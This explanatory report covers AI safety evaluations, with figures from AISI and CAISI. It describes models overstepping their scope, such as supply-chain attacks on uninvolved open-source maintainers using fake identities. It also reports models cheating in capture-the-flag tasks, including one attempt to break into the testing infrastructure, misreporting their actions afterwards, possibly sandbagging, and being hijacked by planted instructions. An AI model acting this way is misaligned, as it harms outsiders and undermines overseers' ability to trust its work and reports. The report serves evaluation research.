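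If OpenAI is right, the false claim about the equation wasn't an attempt to undermine the research, but it would still have misled anyone who relied on the draft. A model can therefore do well in a test for deliberate sabotage and still produce research that nobody should trust. A company deciding how much to check its models' work needs to know how often the models sabotage it and how often the work is untrustworthy for other reasons.

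AISI may not be able to test every new Claude model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The timing of tests matters for sabotage because a company can use a model in its own research before anyone outside has access to it.

### What more scenarios could settle

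Since November 2025, UK AISI's main reservation about the sabotage results has been that its methods might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success. Souly and colleagues added that a model might also wait for some other trigger that they hadn't tested.

More scenarios could address part of this. A model that behaves well when it writes training data might behave differently when it designs a monitor for its successor, and the only way to find out is to test it on such tasks. The move to a suite of 297 scenarios widened the search, which still found no unprompted sabotage. The lowest rate of sabotage that such a search can rule out depends on the number of runs.

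New scenarios could also vary how closely people seem to be watching. In one version, a colleague might review every file before training begins, while in another the colleague is on holiday, the logs are switched off and training starts automatically that night. If a model spoiled the data only in the second version, AISI would have observed the behaviour it is worried about.

But this works only if the model believes the scenario. The testers record everything in both versions, and a model that suspects this has a reason to behave well in both. When AISI asked them, all the models in the April evaluation could reliably tell its scenarios from real use. That doesn't prove that they acted on the difference, but a cautious saboteur that recognised the scenarios could pass a thousand more of them, just as an honest model would. To tell the two apart, AISI would need scenarios that the model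 couldn't recognise, or evidence from real work, which companies can collect themselves. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors the full record of what Astra does in internal use, including its chain of thought.

Running more scenarios also can't reveal sabotage that the judges and human reviewers fail to recognise. To find out whether they miss any, the testers have to try their methods on models they know to be saboteurs.

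Treutlein and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They used three models that had learned in training to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't accuse either harmless model. This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but much weaker evidence that it can catch one that conceals what it is doing. The result also doesn't transfer directly to AISI's tests, which use a different method. AISI could run a similar check on its judges by testing whether they recognise the sabotage records it generated for the continuation test.

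Concealment is a practical concern with the newest models. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it covertly did worse than it could. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. This is a suspicion, and OpenAI has not reported it as a finding. To test it, researchers would need an independent measure of how well Astra can do those tasks when it tries.

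## Simulated cybersecurity challenges and attacks on outsiders

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and very few refusals to help. In a different AISI test, however, Astra sometimes attacked people who had nothing to do with the simulated security exercise it had to solve. Doing well in tests for research sabotage evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in a simulated hacking task.

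The test looks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into a software component and waits for the victim to install it. Most software contains components that other people wrote. Many are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which to accept.

Suppose a hospital's booking system relies on a small free program for formatting dates. Someone who wants the hospital's records could offer the program's maintainer a bug fix that hides a back door. If the maintainer accepts it, the next update carries the back door into the hospital and into every school, shop and airline that uses the program. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that such attacks are common in the real world, for example through infected code on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source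 software.

### A hard exercise with a way out

AISI designed the test after agents had attacked real open-source projects during evaluations, including AISI's own in July 2026. Each of the 100 scenarios is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise that the agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. In one published example, the agent must break into a particular machine and read a file on it. The instructions list two ranges of network addresses as in scope. They list the agent's own part of the network and the machine that checks the answers as out of scope. They don't mention the public internet.

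The agent usually starts with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed. Internet access appears to have been left on by mistake. The agent can keep trying, admit that it cannot find the flag, or look for a workaround in the outside world. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which Souly and colleagues think would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they saw.

AISI modelled the scenarios on known incidents, so the test is good for checking whether newer models repeat failures already seen, but much less suited to discovering new ones. Souly and colleagues write that they are very unlikely to have found every form of undesirable behaviour, and Help Net Security quotes the institute as calling the detection of novel failures "an urgent and open technical question". A separate, more varied set of scenarios did reveal some other misconduct, with Astra setting up fake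 accounts to get free computing power and contacting simulated people for help.

### Five stages of an attack

The researchers divided the behaviour into five stages by analysing it after the runs:

| Stage | What the model does | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates a third party | Looks into an outside project and its maintainer | None |
| Develops and tests an attack | Writes malicious code and tries it out locally | None |
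| Creates a fake identity | Opens an account under an invented name | Yes |
| Influences a human reviewer | Tries to persuade the maintainer to accept the code | Yes |
| Delivers a malicious payload | Tries to get the harmful code into the project | Yes |

In a typical attack, Astra noted that a component of the practice target had the same or a similar name to a real open-source project. It then proposed a supply-chain attack, although nobody had suggested one. It prepared malicious code, opened an account and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code, often with a misleading explanation. In some runs it sent harmless contributions first. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews of its code.

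For some of its results, AISI counts a run as an attack if the model reached any of the last three stages, because looking up a public project harms nobody, but creating a fake account deceives someone outside the exercise. Models don't always go through the stages in order, and some tried to deliver a payload without first trying to influence a reviewer.

The main figures use only the final stage, which includes failed attacks because the simulated maintainer sometimes blocked the malicious code. Help Net Security therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes 29.2% of Astra's runs as completed attacks. That figure is the share of runs in which Astra attempted delivery, whether or not the maintainer blocked the code.

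### Astra against earlier OpenAI models

In the September 2026 results, Astra reached the final stage in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5 never reached it, although AISI tested that model on a smaller set of scenarios. Longer runs might have produced higher rates, since some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create an identity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, gives the opposite ranking, saying that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket, a software-security company, quotes OpenAI's figures in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The post criticises the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings with the opposite result, though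 OpenAI did include them in the system card.

Both rankings may be right, because the tests present different temptations. In ExploitGym Honeypot, a test described in OpenAI's card, the agent has a difficult hacking task and can also reach an off-limits internal server with a planted weakness. A model could learn to leave such a server alone without learning not to attack strangers on the internet. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training. A good score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations if the model trained on something similar to the test.

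Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that Astra behaved better than Sol in a simulated research task. According to OpenAI's card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often mentioned that it was being tested and the testing period was short. A company choosing between the two models would still learn more from a test that resembles its own work than from a general claim that one is better aligned.

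### Eight models from two companies

In September, UK AISI announced that Astra attacked more often than previous OpenAI models, but the comparison left out other companies' models. In November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models on the 100 scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted delivery almost twice as often as Astra.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
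|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
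| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The lowest rates are based on very few attempts. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% reflects an attempt in one run. If the runs were independent, finding no attempts in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% in these scenarios.

The final-stage results also don't show differences between models that rarely or never reached that stage. All eight models frequently investigated an outside project, and every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes went on to develop and test an attack. GPT-5.5 therefore did worse than Opus 5.5 at the earlier stages, even though both have a rate of 0% at the final one.

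Opus 4.8 got further than its 8% suggests. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs, but went on to influence a reviewer in only 6%. In 153 of its 200 runs, the model filled its working memory of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) before it reached the turn limit. It reasoned at much greater length than the other models, and AISI did not let models summarise their work partway through these runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 4.8's rates could be higher in longer tests that allowed this. Only eight runs by other models ended for the same reason, so these early endings affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and the other models in the table.

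### Why Astra has three different rates

The published attack rates for Astra differ. OpenAI's system card gives 12% (60 attacks in 499 runs), the September report gives 29%, and the November report gives 32%.

The 12% comes from an early version of the test, before Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and gave the auditor model extra turns. If some of those turns went to the target, more attacks had time to reach the final stage. The two documents may also count attacks differently, because the card doesn't specify which stage a run had to reach to be among the 60.

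Astra's attack rate more than doubled after AISI fixed errors in the simulation. The rate should have fallen if Astra had attacked only because it spotted errors, so the increase is some evidence against that explanation. The evidence is not strong, because AISI made several changes at once and Astra still usually stated in the November runs that its tool results were fake.

The difference between 29% and 32% is small, and the choice of scenarios may account for it. Souly and colleagues write that they set aside the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. If the 29.2% covers only those 90, it leaves out the scenarios most likely to produce an attack. In the ten, Astra attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. Putting them back gives

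0.9 × 29.2% + 0.1 × 52% ≈ 31.5%,

which is very close to the November figure for all 100.

The reports don't confirm this reading, and chance alone could also produce the gap. A rate of 32% from 300 runs has a margin of error of about five percentage points in each direction. The true margin is wider, because AISI ran each scenario three times and runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. The rise from 29% to 32% therefore isn't good evidence that Astra got worse between September and November. "About 30%" is a fair summary of the model's behaviour in this test, and the 12% figure is out of date.

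### One sentence about scope

The original instructions were somewhat ambiguous because they listed the permitted networks without saying that all others were forbidden. AISI added a sentence forbidding all others and reran the ten scenarios that had most often led to this behavior. Astra attempted delivery in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

The 52% and 8% figures do not apply to the full set of scenarios. In an earlier, less realistic version of the test, a similar clarification cut the attacks from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500, according to the system card. That drop was proportionally steeper.

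Most of the attacks therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. This is useful to anyone who runs agents, since a sentence is easy to add to the instructions. It also makes the main rate of 30% hard to apply elsewhere. A company with stricter instructions than AISI's might see far fewer attacks, and one that gives its agents a goal but no limits might see more.

The gap doesn't excuse everything Astra did, though. A human security tester with the same instructions would hardly take them as permission to deceive a volunteer who had never heard of the exercise. Astra often reasoned about scope before acting, and sometimes attacked a target it had just classed as out of scope. Its justifications in various runs were that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left. Souly and colleagues regard the attacks as a failure to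 follow instructions whether or not the people in them were real.

Four attacks in 49 runs is also too small a sample to estimate the attack rate precisely. If the runs are independent, the true rate in those ten scenarios could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. An operator running thousands of difficult jobs would need protection beyond a clear instruction. AISI recommends monitoring and sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment.

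### Asking permission

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only answer Astra received was the automated message to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. It also frequently attacked without asking anyone.

The 82% is partly encouraging, because a person reading those requests could have refused them. Sol attacked less often but gave the operator no such warning. If Astra accepts a generic reply as consent, however, its requests protect outsiders only when someone is there to read them.

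The default message is partly to blame, because telling someone to use their best judgement sounds like leaving the decision to them. The same exchange could easily occur in other unattended work that uses this message. Operators could replace it with a reply that refuses any request to act outside the listed targets. Astra might still attack, as it did in a few runs after the clarification about scope, but nothing in the reply would suggest that the operator had agreed.

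The system card's numbers differ here too. It reports that Astra tried to ask permission in 81% of cases, and that in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The 81% is almost the same as the figure in the later report. The 27% is harder to compare with the later report's 44%, because the 44% counts runs in which Astra treated such a message as permission, and a model may do that and then fail to carry out the action or abandon it.

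### Why models stopped

When a model did not attack, its chain of thought often included a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted these reasons into objections that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and practical obstacles that the model had met or expected to meet.

Opus 5 ruled out an attack as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Mythos 5, by contrast, gave up in one run because it could not get an email account or open a GitHub account. In its reasoning, it left the plan open in case a new opportunity appeared.

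This makes the 60% for Mythos 5 look worse. When it didn't attempt delivery, the main reason was difficulty, so much of the remaining 40% reflects failure rather than restraint. The 0% for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring for the same reason, because a model that stops when it can't open an account may continue once it or its successor can.

AISI suggests that growing skill may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then Astra. Skill has continued to improve since. In December 2026, Help Net Security reported that Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, building and repairing their own tools. An obstacle that stops one model may therefore not stop the next. But these runs measured ability on an authorised target, so they don't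 show that GPT-6.2 Astra would attack outsiders.

The reasons are only a rough guide, because many transcripts contained a mixture of them, some were hard to interpret, and the reason a model writes down isn't necessarily what caused it to stop. Astra's behavior is the hardest to explain. Its main stated reason for not attacking was that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, but many of its attempts also stalled at the simulated CAPTCHAs, so practical obstacles played a part too.

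More skilled models do not necessarily attack more often. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both newer than Mythos 5, attempted delivery only once in a combined 600 runs. When they held back, they mostly cited scope or harm, and those reasons should still apply as models become more skilled. Anthropic may have fixed part of the problem, but these models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion.

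## Closed networks of real machines: attack skill and cheating

Unlike the supply-chain simulations, a cyber range measures capability, because the testers tell the agent to break in. The agent attacks real software, so the testers can check whether it succeeded, for example by seeing whether it obtained the right data.

However, the software can't confirm that an agent followed the rules while reaching the goal. For that, testers still have to read the transcript or have another model read it.

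### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's internal network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so it doesn't have to get past the company's outer defences.

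From there the agent has to complete 32 steps, which TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes as checkpoints in a largely sequential chain. The agent explores the network, breaks into web applications, steals login details and moves from machine to machine. Later it has to compromise the system the fictional company uses to build and release software. This is also a supply-chain attack, but the target is authorised. The last step is to get sensitive data out of a protected database.

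The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones. The agent uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and receives compaction messages on long attempts.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three full completions, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps and, on the whole, did not come close to completing the range.

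OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range a few weeks later, in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cited this and other test results as a sign that the head start promised to cyber defenders was disappearing. In May, however, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The post also gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, without explaining the change from 2.

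Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 completions in 10 would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The difference between GPT-5.5's two results is therefore not meaningful. If this cyber range were the only evidence, even the improvement in Mythos Preview could be due to chance.

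But AISI had a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete it, but the newer version of Mythos Preview did in 3 of 10 attempts. The results from both ranges together are reasonable evidence that the model had improved.

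Both versions had the same name, which confused public discussion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people who thought GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the earlier version. Scores on many of the tests used for the comparison were also too close to the maximum to show a large difference.

By July, completing the range was no longer unusual. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed-weight models (whose files the developer keeps private) had done it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The report doesn't name them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 did worse, but Moonshot has since released the model's files, and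 nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### What a completion proves

AISI concluded from the first completions that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off security alerts.

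Suppose an agent tries several hundred stolen passwords on a company's payroll server. In a real company, the server might lock the account after the fifth attempt and alert an analyst, who disconnects the machine the agent is using. In The Last Ones, the agent can keep trying until a password works.

The lack of defenders also affects how to interpret the success rate. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.7⁵). An attacker who tried five similar, unmonitored networks could expect roughly those odds. But if the target were a single company, competent security staff might block further attempts after the first one failed.

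The range's builders also put in a route to the database. A real network may have no such route, or may have one that nobody knows about. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges for testing AI attackers, found that current systems missed hidden points of entry, struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and left warning signs when defences were present. Its results varied widely from run to run, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from ten attempts.

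Some tests don't use planted weaknesses. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, has a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and some of them require the model to discover a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a model will find a challenge.

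UK AISI has also tried models on a copy of its own research platform, to help defend it. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. Models can therefore find weaknesses that no test designer planted, but experienced staff worked with them here, so the exercise is a poor guide to what an agent would do alone.

By April, AISI had recognised that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. The hardened range Zero Energy only partly meets this need, because it also has no security staff on watch.

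### Failure at a fixed budget

Every attempt needs a limit, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run indefinitely at the tester's expense. AISI usually limits the number of tokens, and it allows 100 million per attempt at The Last Ones.

Token limits used to matter little. According to earlier work by UK AISI and Irregular, many models got stuck early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost without improving results. Newer models use the extra tokens to check their work, abandon a bad approach and try another. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

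The same study found that models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. AISI summarises skill on these tasks as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task can take an expert for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

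The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI, as of May the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The new version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the smaller budget, so the set can't show how much longer a task the model could handle.

Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, which matter most to anyone worried about serious attacks. It can also distort the measured rate of progress. AISI found that progress among models released over the previous year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

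Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens in April, so it might have done better with a larger budget. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. At the Opus price, ten times as many tokens would cost around $850, which a criminal group expecting a ransom could probably afford.

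Extra tokens made little difference on a set of healthcare questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works. Hacking allows many such checks, so a failed hacking test is especially weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to skill or budget. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the problems found in a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's automated tests. In Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure showed very little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A model may also underperform deliberately, and AISI has tested ten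 methods of detecting this.

A completed task is much stronger evidence than a failed one because it shows the model can do the task, but only if the model did it the way the testers intended.

### How often models cheat

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of rule-breaking in its own capture-the-flag challenges, each of which limits what the agent may do. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

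All five models in the study tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

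The figure for GPT-5.4 is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The differences among the three OpenAI models are therefore too small to rank them. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to explain by chance, assuming AISI ran both models about equally often.

An AI monitor produced the counts by reading each run's reasoning and actions. AISI's staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases, though any remaining false alarms would make the rates too high.

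The models often searched the internet for a solution, attacked a machine that wasn't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Each of these counts as one run with cheating, but they differ greatly in seriousness. Looking up a published solution spoils a test, whereas attacking the computer that hosts the test could damage somebody's systems.

More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of a model's training have a large effect. Developers' rankings also differed between tests. Anthropic's models had the two lowest cheating rates here, but its Mythos 5 later had the highest rate of attempted delivery in the supply-chain simulations.

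### Asking the model

AISI found that asking models afterwards, which would be the easiest way to detect cheating, was unreliable. The models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

Their chains of thought weren't much more dependable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself sets how much it reasons before each step. Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A model that reasons about the rules may still break them. In one run, Sol wrote that using a particular interface might violate its instructions, then took a different forbidden action.

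A company that runs agents on its own systems will miss many violations if it relies on an agent's final report to find out whether the agent stayed within its limits. The company needs a record of what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the machines it contacted.

### What cheating does to a score

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at hacking tasks. It solves the task properly in 60, gets the flag by cheating in 12 and fails in 28. Its score is 72% if the testers count cheating as success, 60% if they count it as failure, and about 68% (60 out of 88) if they discard those 12 attempts.

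None of these scores clearly measures the model's true ability. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Counting it as failure is right only if the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, and it may just have found an easier way. Discarding the attempts works only if the model cheats about equally often on easy and hard tasks.

The effect can be far larger than in this example. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks about 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure. Discarding the cheating attempts would have left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

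AISI says its staff manually review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. This review makes the completions of The Last Ones more credible, but it depends on reviewers recognising every shortcut in very long transcripts. AISI warns that the review slows its work and that pressure to publish quickly could make it harder to review transcripts properly.

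### Rule-breaking without a planned temptation

Cheating is also evidence about propensity. In the cheating study, the testers wanted to measure hacking skill, but the models broke the rules anyway, and no auditor model had created the opportunity or hinted that they should take it. In the supply-chain simulations, by contrast, the testers chose scenarios likely to lead models out of scope, so it is reasonable to ask how much the design contributed.

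In one case, AISI misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Nobody planned this as a test of how an agent handles an impossible task, but real jobs often include such tasks. A customer may ask for a file deleted last year, or a manager may want a report from a database the agent has no permission to open. The episode shows that an agent may respond to such an obstacle by attacking a system outside its task, though a single case can't show how often this would happen.

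The rates of 8% to 14% don't apply directly to such jobs either. The models were told to hack, and a model that has spent hours breaking into machines may be more willing to break into another than a model that has spent those hours sorting invoices. METR believes that the task instructions and the prompts in the surrounding software can also affect how often models cheat. A company could learn more by counting violations in its own agents' records than by applying AISI's percentages to those agents.

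CAISI has also found cheating in its own evaluations. On 28 July, a week after the study came out, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, which led to the discovery of the attacks in its live-internet test.

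## Tests by other governments' institutes and joint exercises

In late 2025, before AISI published its study, CAISI staff built a tool and used it to search the transcripts of CAISI's earlier evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers implemented it. AISI counts only out-of-scope or forbidden actions, but under CAISI's definition a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

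| Test | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

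These rates are far below AISI's 8% to 14%, but AISI counted attempts, while CAISI counted only successes. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successes. For example, all 14 models in its Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed right.

The averages also don't show the large differences between models and tasks. CAISI found five SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests without properly fixing the software. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, in about 1% of its 498 tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. If CAISI closed those loopholes, the 4.8% would fall even if the models stayed the same.

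To find these cases, CAISI gave each transcript and the task's intended solution to three reviewer models, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported, but the reviewer models may have missed others.

### Hijacking an agent with planted text

CAISI has also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email or a web page. For example, if someone asks an agent to summarise their emails, one of them might contain an instruction to send a login code to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the outside text as a single input, with no clear separation between them.

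CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* dates from January 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test by researchers at ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In every scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across planted instructions for a different one. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task.

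The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, to write new attacks for this model. The red team developed them on some of the office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

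The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were. A hijacking rate depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the model, unlike the rate in AISI's supply-chain simulations, where nobody was trying to make the model attack.

CAISI also looked at five planted tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average on a single attempt, and the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others needed only a few tries. Which attacks succeed matters more to a company than the average, because an agent that runs a stranger's program can do far more damage than one that sends a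 harmless email.

Later models were still vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a resistant model and use it against an agent built on a weaker one.

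### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI tested how easily agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek could be hijacked. It reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

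The announcement gives this ratio without the rates behind it. Rates of 1% and 12% would produce the same ratio as 8% and 96%, but a company choosing a model would react very differently to the two pairs. The announcement was also openly political. The US commerce secretary used it to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and CAISI's duties include assessing the AI of America's adversaries. This is a good reason to want the underlying figures, though it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

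CAISI's reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) include no hijacking results. CAISI resumed publishing them in July 2026 with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). By then it had a private test, HijackEval, which simulates an office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents.

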